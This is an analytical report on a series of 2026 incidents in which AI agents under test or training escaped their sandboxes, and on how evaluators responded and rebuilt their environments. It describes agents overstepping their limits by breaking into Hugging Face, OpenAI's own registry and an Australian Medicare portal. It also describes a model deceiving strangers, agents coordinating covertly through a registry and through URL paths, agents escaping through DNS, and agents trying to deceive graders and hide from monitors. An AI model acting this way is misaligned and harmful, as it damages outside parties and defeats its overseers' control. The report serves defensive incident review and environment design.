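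AISI also seems to have learned little about what it was trying to measure by allowing internet access. The ranges' intended solutions did not involve strangers. According to the summary under Schneier's post, Mythos 5 never captured the flag in a run with unsanctioned actions. If so, the 34.5 hours it spent on people outside the test did not count towards its score. AISI did learn that the model would deceive people to complete a task, which is important, but it could have learned this more safely. Its later simulated experiments reproduced the behaviour many times without contacting anyone.

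The need for realism justifies letting agents read public pages and download tools, but not letting them open accounts, message strangers or submit code to other people's projects. These kinds of access are not always easy to separate, as OpenAI found with its web cache. But AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have restricted this one too. AISI can recruit volunteers to measure how well a model deceives people.

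Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, put more weight on supervision. He told Scientific American that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had a lack of monitoring in common: "You just don't test without monitoring." Monitoring would probably have cut the worst run short, but it might not have prevented the first message to a stranger, because an agent can send one before anybody has read the alert. An evaluator that allows live access therefore needs a system that can block an action and people who can stop a run.

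AISI has since accepted much of this criticism. It said in August that it would justify each use of internet access, and on 1 October it announced a redesign of its test environment.

### A public body as tester and source of harm

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Its job is to identify dangerous models before the public is exposed to them. In July, one of its tests exposed members of the public to a model in a more dangerous configuration than anyone could buy.

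This gives AISI an interest in how people explain the incident. It wrote that it exists to uncover precisely this kind of behaviour. The finding is valuable, but AISI had set out to compare two ranges, and it learned of the deception from a network alert. The developers have the opposite interest. OpenAI emphasised that the test conditions differed from ordinary use, which is true but does not explain why its model used connections that the prompt had forbidden. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought that talk of models "going rogue" could obscure the human decisions behind the incident. AISI's decisions were part of the cause, but so was the model, given how differently other models behaved in the same simulated scenarios.

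AISI's openness counts in its favour. Within a week it published a 35-page report that included the exact prompt, so outsiders could see AISI's own mistakes as well as the models' behaviour. Schneier noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the exact prompts for their incidents. However, AISI declined Scientific American's requests for an interview, and the government did not make its staff available. AISI briefed the NCSC on the day, but both belong to the same government, so outside scrutiny matters more here than it would for a company that answers to a separate regulator. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident.

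AISI also depends on the companies whose models it judges, because it gets access to the models through voluntary agreements. The developers could agree to remove their classifiers for a test, and AISI could accept the risk to its own systems, but neither could consent for people whose systems the model might reach over the internet. Martin suggested that clearer civil liability might help with failures in testing, though he was wary of rushing to legislate after each incident. It would matter to the two developers whether such rules covered government testers as well as private ones.

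## Alerts, shutdowns and notices at OpenAI

AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts about its agents on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026, but staff shut down the ExploitGym evaluation and kept it shut only after the third. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's responders did investigate each alert, and on 27 June they worked out much of what was happening but let it continue.

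### The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July

The first alert was for a port sweep in the research environment, in which a program tries to connect to many machines to see which services respond. OpenAI's responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package registry as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

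OpenAI's report does not give the responders' reasons. Port sweeps are ordinary in a hacking test, which may be why this one did not worry them, but the agents were sweeping OpenAI's own network, not an assigned target. The responders also did not know that agents had taken administrator rights over the registry the evening before. The registry's list of users would probably have shown the two administrator accounts that the agents had created. The report does not say whether anyone had told the on-call staff what another OpenAI team had noticed in May.

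After the second alert, on 5 July, the responders found the takeover and rebuilt the registry, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations two days later. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI was about to give them the same kind of task behind the same kind of registry. This made the response less reasonable than it would have been against an outside attacker who had lost their way in. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although the responders of 27 June had identified it. The three outside requests that the rebuilt registry blocked on 6 July were another warning that some agents were still looking for a way out.

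At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool raised the third alert after detecting unusual calls to OpenAI's identity systems from the registry's accounts. Responders saw no link to Hugging Face, which had announced its break-in three days earlier. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the third alert. Stopping them was the right decision this time, but the agents had already read the 956 secrets. All three alerts fell on a weekend, and the third arrived at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The report does not include the time when someone first looked at the third alert, so it is unclear how much of the delay passed before anyone saw it and how much was spent investigating.

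### How the two companies found the match

OpenAI's security team traced a stolen signing key to the agents' storage account at Organization 1 and saved the account's files. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two while dealing with its own break-in.

That alone did not prove that both companies were looking at the same agents, because two attackers can steal the same credential. But Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's registry and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation. These two matches left little doubt that the agents were the same.

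OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face first found the registry's name. If Hugging Face had the name by 17 July, an exchange of technical traces that day might have identified the agents before they broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

### Containment, in order

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17:37 UTC | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the evaluation |
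| 20 July, first hours | Removed containers and administrator accounts that models had created, disabled the repositories used for messages, and closed known routes to administrator rights |
| 20 July, later steps | Told Hugging Face of the connection, blocked ExploitGym from starting at all, and began cutting research containers off from outside networks, the web cache and the registry |
| 21 July | Disclosed the incident publicly |
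| By 23 July | Recorded all workloads of the research model's family as shut down and locked away the model weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI stopped the evaluation first and finished shutting down the model days later. The research model's behavior wasn't specific to one benchmark, so its other runs were also a risk. In an August post, OpenAI said that immediately after the incident it had paused frontier model runs that could execute code in its research clusters, which would have limited what the remaining copies could do. But the version found on 29 July shows that OpenAI did not have a complete list of the copies it was running.

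OpenAI then began a wider pause, halting reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned runs were still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. The September pause was separate.

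### The new procedure

In August, OpenAI set out a new procedure, parts of which it was still building. Its chain-of-thought monitors now feed a system that is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Anyone who answers a page may end the experiment. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

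Under the new rule, the staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule could also have made a large difference on 19 July. Even if the notification and the teams had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI wrote the 30-minute rule for monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions. A conventional security tool raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, and the report does not say whether the rule also applies to such alerts. It should, because responders can lose just as much time to either kind.

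"Conclusively" is also open to interpretation. The research team helps decide whether the alert is false, and a pause would interrupt that team's work. On 27 June the responders correctly traced the port sweep to a hacking test. Staff under pressure could easily take an explanation like that as proof that nothing is wrong.

Severity triggers should help with this. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, each with a set response. Its examples are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. The agents of 27 June were at least coordinating without authorisation, so under such a list the on-call staff would have had to escalate, whatever they thought of the port sweep.

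OpenAI has also promised to decide who may pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart, but the report does not name the people or teams who will have this authority. The new protocol becomes part of OpenAI's existing incident response plan, and the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has sections on triage, investigation and external reporting. A written plan does little if the person on call at the weekend does not know which cases it covers.

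In August, OpenAI was still developing two tools. One would halt every evaluation of a given type, or every run with a given kind of agent or task, across the company. The other would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

### Whether the new monitoring would have caught the July agents

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first read files from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 on 11 July, but they had been reaching the internet since 00:06 on 8 July. The claim would therefore hold even if the monitoring had missed the first two full days of forbidden internet access.

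OpenAI found that the agents were highly explicit in their reasoning even when they tried to deceive the automated graders. It also ran a safeguard from its coding product, a second model that reviews risky actions, on some of the July runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI's new monitoring also covers research runs, which the old monitoring mostly left out. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the new monitoring checks a model's internal activity at each token (a small piece of text) the model produces, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators with more computing power.

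But the August report gives no test results for the claim. To check it, an outside reviewer would have to replay the July transcripts in order through a fixed version of the monitor and record when it first paged someone. Even that would overstate the monitor's performance, because OpenAI improved its review methods with hindsight from this incident. Runs that weren't used to build the monitor would be a fairer test. The run in which an agent got past a network filter on 20 September is a good candidate, since the expanded monitoring should have been in place by then. The time between that agent's first forbidden connection and the first page would be more informative than any replay.

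The reviewer would also need the monitor's false-alarm rate. OpenAI has said that its retrospective review spanned billions of runs. If that means two billion over the roughly nine months since November 2025, OpenAI was producing more than seven million runs a day. A monitor that wrongly paged staff once in 100,000 runs would send about 74 false pages a day, or one every 20 minutes. Staff could not investigate each page properly, and pausing the activity each time would bring research to a halt. The harder part of the claim to establish is that the monitor can catch the July agents with a tolerable rate of false alarms, and OpenAI has not published its false-alarm rate.

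Finally, a replay only covers agents that did not hide from this monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's own tests in September found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while concealing their activity from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that takes more effort.

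Paging someone also only notifies them. On 27 June, a person received the alert, understood much of it and let the run continue.

### The Medicare portal

Nine days before that first alert, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system, and no alert led anyone to act. While working on a task about medical spending, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent took both public and non-public data.

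The portal's server ran instructions sent through its public reporting page without requiring an account. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials.

The break-in happened during OpenAI's internal work, not customer use. OpenAI said the Australian breaches occurred during an evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, referred more broadly to "internal training and evaluation" in a statement about several government websites, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The Medicare case therefore most likely happened during an evaluation, though evidently not a hacking test, and some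 of the others may have happened during training.

The agent got into the portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days later, during the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, another 29 days later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that. Most of the delay occurred because OpenAI hadn't noticed the incident. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about it and chose to wait.

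During those weeks, on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the break-in (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026).

OpenAI eventually gave notice in a five-paragraph email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and staff opened it the next afternoon during their daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, the same day. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

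### The hearing in Sydney

On 6 October Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney and apologised. He gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff had also seen the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

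The second reason explains the choice of inbox, but the first is weak because the email covered little more than which service the agent had reached, how it got in and what it had touched. OpenAI may not have known all this on 12 August, but it knew that the portal had a flaw. Until Services Australia learned of the flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

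He also said he did not think staff had used AI to write the email, and offered to check. According to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, the Guardian then reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of it, including the wording, and that people had reviewed and sent it. This matters much less than the delay, but it meant another correction for a company that had come to rebuild trust.

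OpenAI has since changed its rule. Kwon told the committee that the company would notify affected parties at once, even when it did not fully understand what had happened. As evidence, he cited a more recent case in which OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours. KBC does not say when the 48 hours began. OpenAI's most capable models were paused for most of the preceding week, so the period probably began when OpenAI discovered the case, not when the agent acted. If so, the case shows that OpenAI now sends notices faster, but not that it detects break-ins faster.

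By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its review of past runs covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the same hearing that its own search of past transcripts found no comparable case in Australia.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a legal duty to report such break-ins. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, the Australian government has since accepted a rapid review's recommendations, including immediate reporting of incidents and a regulator that can impose penalties, and plans to legislate them in 2027.

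### The September escape and the pause

On Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past the network rules around its sandbox and reached a public chatbot. The failure was in the handling of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and OpenAI blamed a configuration error. The incident happened during training, in a reinforcement-learning run, according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*.

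OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. This went much further than the response of 5 July, although the known harm was far smaller, since this agent had contacted a chatbot while the July agents had taken over a server. By September OpenAI was treating an agent's escape as reason enough to stop, without waiting to learn what the agent had done outside.

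The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Grace L. (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses AI Training After Agents Bypass Restrictions*, also mentioned unexpected actions involving US government data. OpenAI attributes the pause to the escape of 20 September. The two explanations are compatible if the disclosures about government sites added to the pressure. Probing a website is not the same as breaking into it, so these reports alone do not put the US sites in the same category as the Medicare portal.

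OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In July, it had restarted within two days of finding the takeover. Before restarting in October, it had its own agents attack the new defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. It also decided to train frontier models without access to the live internet, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reported.

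OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. For three weeks, anyone outside the company relying on its announcement of the pause would have had no reason to think that training had resumed.

### What a response plan has to settle

One person on call should be able to stop a run without asking anyone, because stopping by mistake wastes some computing time, which is less serious than the harm a stranger may suffer if the run wrongly continues. Continuing after a serious alert should require at least two people to agree, one of them from outside the team that owns the run. OpenAI's new procedure lets responders stop a run on their own but does not require this agreement to continue one. The same rule should apply to restarts. Whoever approves a restart needs to have read every earlier alert about the same agents, since the leaders who dealt with the 5 July takeover did not know what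 the 27 June responders had found.

The plan also has to list what staff must save before they clean up. OpenAI kept the compromised registry's storage on 5 July, and the files it saved from the Organization 1 account led it to Hugging Face. Responders also wiped machines and deleted accounts, which is necessary but destroys traces. Some traces may disappear before responders act. OpenAI's timeline records that containers and disks created by agents were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, but does not identify who deleted them. Logs therefore have to go somewhere the agents cannot write to. Investigators also need the prompts, the network records and a locked copy of the model so that they can repeat the run later.

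A company must decide separately how long to keep the records. The Medicare transcripts were almost two months old when OpenAI recognised what they contained, and a company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would never have found out. Outsiders may also have a claim on the evidence. By late August the attorney general of Alabama had sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios.

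The company should first notify the owner of the affected system, through a contact that someone monitors around the clock. If the system belongs to a government, the company should also notify the national cyber agency. The notice period should begin when the company has good reason to think its agent entered someone else's system, not when the investigation ends. Legal deadlines may set an outer limit, but a victim with an open flaw or a stolen password needs to know sooner.

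An early notice can state what is still uncertain, and the recipient can decide how much effort to spend on it. The argument for waiting is that early notices will sometimes be wrong, and each one takes up the recipient's time. Services Australia's staff needed several days to confirm a flaw that was real. But early contact had already helped OpenAI. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials before it knew how the two cases were connected, and the reply helped it identify its own agents the same day. Three weeks later, it had the Medicare incident on record and decided to wait for a fuller account.

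## How the environments were rebuilt

Stopping a run quickly limits the harm after an agent gets out. After the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI also rebuilt their test environments so that fewer agents would get out. Each had a different problem to fix. OpenAI's agents had broken through services inside the environment, Anthropic had relied on a vendor's settings that neither company had tested, and AISI had deliberately given agents internet access.

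In its August plan, OpenAI listed its improvements under the heading "Changes made" but described many of them as still under way. Anthropic separated finished from planned work more clearly in its post of 31 August. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had made, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, all three changes it promised in August. It called this the first phase of the work.

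| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Done: micro VMs for all workloads in the research container environment | Done: stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests | Already used virtual machines in July |
| Internet access | Done: cut outbound access on 20 July. Under way in August: a short list of approved destinations | Done: no internet by default in cyber tests | Done: tighter controls |
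| Live monitoring | Done: training and evaluation of frontier models. Goal: every workload with tools | Done: a classifier that blocks escape attempts in internal cyber tests | Done: monitoring of evaluations as they run |
| Attacks on its own controls | Done: first assessments. Under way: continuous attacks by its own models | Done: models probe its sandboxes. Continuing: attacks on the virtualisation software | Used frontier models in July to look for misconfigurations |
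| Test design | Case-by-case clearance before a test may run again | Done: rules on stated scope and solvable tasks | Done: reassessed its tests and their environments |

Two weeks after AISI's report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to work with the industry to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

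### Virtual machines and network rules

On 20 July, OpenAI began to require a micro VM for every workload in its research container environment. Each micro VM has its own kernel, which protects against flaws like the one agents had used the day before to take over a host machine. However, the agents had escaped from the package registry's container, which a rule covering only their own sandboxes would have left unchanged. OpenAI therefore also plans to isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services that agents can still reach.

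Virtual machines can fail too. On 9 July, two agents broke out of their sandboxes and took over the virtual machine around them. Virtualisation software, which creates virtual machines, may also have flaws. Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to what it calls more robust isolation, without naming the technology. It is also using unreleased models to attack the virtualisation software so that it can fix what they find.

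The network needs rules enforced outside the machine an agent runs on, because an agent that controls a machine can change any rule the machine enforces. One of the 9 July agents tried to reach the internet from the virtual machine it had taken over, but OpenAI's outbound controls stopped it. OpenAI now wants two layers of network rules for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster, so that the cluster's rules should still hold if an agent takes over the sandbox. OpenAI is also adding controls to keep agents and hijacked services from changing their own network boundaries, as agents did on 19 July when they created public load balancers.

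Both layers allow connections only to a list of approved destinations. A list of forbidden sites would be much weaker, since nobody can name every site an agent might misuse. But an agent can also misuse an approved site, depending on what the site lets visitors do. If the site accepts uploads, an agent can use it to pass on stolen data, and if it fetches pages for its users, an agent can reach the rest of the internet through it. The July agents used several public services in these ways.

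Agents that are allowed to read pages but not upload anything can still send messages by putting them in the web addresses they request. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, an agent writes an answer and a question into the path of an address on a site where a shared page lists such addresses, so other agents can read them. A gateway that inspects requests can catch some of this, for example by flagging unusually long addresses or a sudden rise in traffic. OpenAI plans to monitor approved connections for intrusions, data leaving the environment and unusual volume.

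### How an agent can get out without a direct connection

OpenAI's agents got online in July even though they had no direct connection to the internet. A simplified drawing shows how this can happen. Each arrow means that one system may open a connection to another.

```
sandbox ---> registry ----> internet
sandbox ---> web cache ---> internet
             registry ----> secrets store
```

No arrow runs from the sandbox to the internet, so a reviewer who checks only the sandbox's own rules will find nothing wrong. To find what an agent might reach, the reviewer can mark every system that an arrow leads to from the sandbox, then repeat this from each marked system until no new ones turn up. The first round marks the registry and the web cache, and the second marks the internet and the secrets store.

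This method counts an arrow even when the service is not supposed to pass requests along. The registry is only supposed to fetch packages, but an agent that finds a flaw in it may be able to use any of its connections. OpenAI's agents found several such flaws. A designer should therefore assume that an agent will eventually control every system it can connect to.

Repairing individual flaws still leaves agents a path to the internet through the registry, which is why OpenAI's rebuilt registry failed within two days. Removing that path requires disconnecting the registry from the internet. A tester can do this with a package snapshot, a fixed collection of packages that agents can read but not change. A separate import machine, which agents cannot reach, downloads the packages, checks them and writes them to the snapshot.

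```
import machine ---> internet
import machine ---> package snapshot
sandbox ----------> package snapshot
```

When the marking is repeated from the sandbox, the first round marks the snapshot. The second marks nothing, because an agent that takes over the snapshot's server cannot open a connection to anything from there.

Packages must also move only from the import machine to the sandbox. If the import machine kept connecting to a server that agents had tampered with, that server could attack it. The import machine should therefore write each new snapshot to a fresh server. A tester can instead attach the snapshot to the sandbox as a read-only disk, which removes the need for a server.

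A snapshot would also have prevented the message board because, unlike a caching registry, it stores nothing on request.

If the tester replaces only the registry, the agent can still reach the internet through the web cache. OpenAI's plan rules out direct and indirect internet access for high-risk workloads, which may use only a cached service that specific tasks need. OpenAI lets other research workloads fetch live pages case by case, so the high-risk ones apparently get stored copies of web pages, similar to the snapshot used for packages.

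Drawings like this one tend to leave things out, such as the DNS server. Most networks have one, and it usually forwards queries about unfamiliar website names to servers on the internet. That connection needs an arrow too, since a DNS error let OpenAI's agent out on 20 September. In a closed test, the DNS server can answer queries for the names the test uses and refuse all others.

Some connections may have to stay. In its rules for outside testers, Anthropic allows one connection, to the service that runs the model. In April 2026, AISI tested how much an agent could learn in a similar position. It put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox whose only outside access was through internal proxies to language models, and told it to find out what it could about its surroundings. AISI reported that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out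 part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research.

Some of the clues were domain names in the network settings and security certificates. The agent had not escaped, but the same information would be useful to an attacker, and a model can also use it to recognize that it is in a test. Neutral names for machines and certificates would remove some of the clues. The connection is unnecessary if the software that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, as it does in Inspect.

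### How much a second control adds

OpenAI concluded from the July incident that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. If two controls each fail in 1% of runs and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of runs. If they always fail for the same reason, both fail in 1% of runs, and the second control adds nothing.

Most pairs of controls share some causes of failure but not all. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has. Suppose that each control fails in 1% of runs, and that a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause while the rest are independent. The shared cause makes both fail in 0.1% of runs, and coincidence adds about 0.008%. The total of roughly 0.11% is eleven times the figure for fully independent controls.

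These differences are large at the scale of real tests. Over 17,960 runs, the size of a two-model ExploitGym evaluation, agents would get past both controls about twice if the controls were independent, 19 times if they shared a tenth of their failures, and 180 times if they shared all of them. Even with independent controls, there would be an 83% chance that at least one run gets past both. A third independent control that fails 1% of the time would cut that chance to about 2%.

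Causes that can make two controls fail together are easy to overlook. Two firewalls may run the same software with the same flaw, or take their settings from the same file. One administrator account may be able to switch both off. A mistaken belief can also make two controls fail at once, as when Anthropic's wrong assumptions about internet access undermined both its tests and its first search for incidents.

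A single configuration error let the agent out in September. Either OpenAI's second layer did not yet cover that traffic, or the same error got past both layers.

The calculation also assumes that controls fail by accident, but an agent searches for failures, and once it gets past one control it can spend the rest of its time on the next. It may also leave notes that help other agents. The 0.01% figure is therefore a best case, and testers should not use it as an estimate for a real environment.

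### Credentials for a single run

OpenAI removed the shared registry credential from new workloads in early July, but its August plan does not mention replacing it with a separate, short-lived credential for each run. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends giving every agent such a credential, with narrow permissions and a way to revoke it.

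The software that starts a run could create a credential that only allows reading packages and expires at the run's time limit. This would make it easier to trace and cut off a single run, and a credential an agent left for its successors would soon stop working.

Separate credentials would not have prevented the June takeover, which exploited a flaw in the registry's checks. Using no credentials is better, and is possible when a snapshot contains only public packages. When a credential is unavoidable, testers can keep it out of the agent's reach. Anthropic tells outside testers to store the keys for its models outside the environment. A relay outside the environment can add the key to each request, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key.

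The American practices apply the same idea to machines, recommending single-use infrastructure where possible. If OpenAI had given each run its own registry and destroyed it afterwards, the administrator accounts and plugins that agents created in June would have disappeared with it.

### Monitors that can stop a run

Anthropic's earliest known incidents went unnoticed for months. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained in a letter to the company that it found nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic has conceded that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones.

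It has since built a classifier that monitors its internal cyber tests as they run. When the model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stronger than OpenAI's system that monitors a model's reasoning, which alerts staff and leaves the decision to them.

Blocking is hard to get right in a hacking test, because the model is supposed to probe and break into something. Anthropic therefore wants monitors to have the scope of each exercise, so they can distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on the environment. A monitor that ends too many legitimate runs would also distort the results.

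During training, a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the behaviour. Anthropic modified its classifier for training to reduce that risk, but did not explain how. It also tries not to reward or penalise a model for its written reasoning, since that might teach the model to hide what it is thinking. This spring it found that misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to reward or penalise that reasoning.

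The problem may be getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored were weakening. Testers therefore also need alarms that do not depend on what the model writes.

OpenAI is adding tripwires, and the American practices suggest similar devices called canaries. For example, a tester might leave a fake password on a machine that no agent should be able to reach. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the password, so any attempt to log in with it means that something has crossed a boundary. Such an alarm should produce few false reports, but it works only if the agent tries the password.

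The systems that check identities and permissions are another source of evidence not written by the agents. TechRadar criticised the American practices for leaving identity out of their list of layers to monitor, which covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. OpenAI's experience supports this criticism. Unusual calls to its identity systems triggered the alert of 19 July, which led OpenAI to stop its tests. OpenAI now includes these systems in the basic monitoring it is setting up across its research environments.

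### Attacking one's own controls

OpenAI warned that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap in a secure environment. It is developing tools that use its own models to test its defences regularly. In August, its existing security teams had made only initial assessments, but its agents tested the new defences before training resumed on 1 October.

Anthropic asks outside testers to run such an exercise before an evaluation. The model first reads the sandbox's configuration and looks for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox has no internet access during the exercise and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, because a successful escape could otherwise cause the incident the exercise is meant to prevent. Under the similar American practices, operators should use AI systems for these attacks only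 where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

A model's failure to escape is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure unless the model has tried many times. If 300 separate attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true escape rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, agents would escape in about 180 of 17,960 runs. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length because an evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs. The calculation assumes that the model tries as hard to escape in the sandbox test as it would in the evaluation, where an unsolved task gives it a reason to keep looking for a way out.

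Anthropic also reviewed transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tools to reach outside resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. None of these had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox, and Anthropic was still fixing them at the end of August. The findings are useful because a misconfiguration that is harmless in one test may be dangerous in another with a different target or a more capable model.

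Attacking a test environment's defences cannot find every problem. In March 2026, AISI published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers, and on 7 July it described an exercise in which frontier models searched its research platform for misconfigurations. Less than three weeks later, AISI's agents were deceiving strangers through internet access that it had deliberately given them. No search for faults would have flagged that access, because the environment was working as designed. Someone therefore also has to review what a test allows agents to do.

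The American agencies also advise operators to confirm that monitors, logs, lists of approved destinations and shutdown mechanisms still work before restarting any agents. Irregular, whose misconfigured environment exposed four developers, has described additional work to document its set-ups and revalidate its environments, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

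### Tasks that give agents less reason to leave

Anthropic now wants every prompt to state which targets the model may attack, what it may do to them and which networks it must leave alone. Such a prompt might read, "Attack only the machine at this address. Do not contact any other system. If the machine does not respond, stop and report the fault." Several of the agents that caused harm had been unable to reach their target. The prompt's last sentence lets a model in that position report the fault instead of looking for another way in.

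A plain prohibition prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks in AISI's later experiments, although an instruction of this kind will not contain a model that ignores it. Few other measures are as easy to adopt, since writing a paragraph takes minutes and does not make the intended task any harder.

Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. The best check is to run a known solution in the same environment before the evaluation starts, which would expose unreachable targets and faulty tasks. This works for exercises the tester built, but not for a benchmark like ExploitGym, where nobody knows whether some of the vulnerabilities can be exploited. OpenAI would do better to separate the 198 tasks that no model has solved from the rest, and run them with stronger isolation and a shorter time limit. If it dropped them instead, it would not notice when a new model solved one.

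Impossible tasks are useful when testers choose them deliberately. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour, and it has since added a capture-the-flag task with a faulty set-up and no solution within the allowed scope. The right response is to stop, so the task measures whether a model will respect a boundary when it cannot succeed. A capability test with an accidental fault measures the same thing, but the tester does not know this and may not have isolated the test as it requires.

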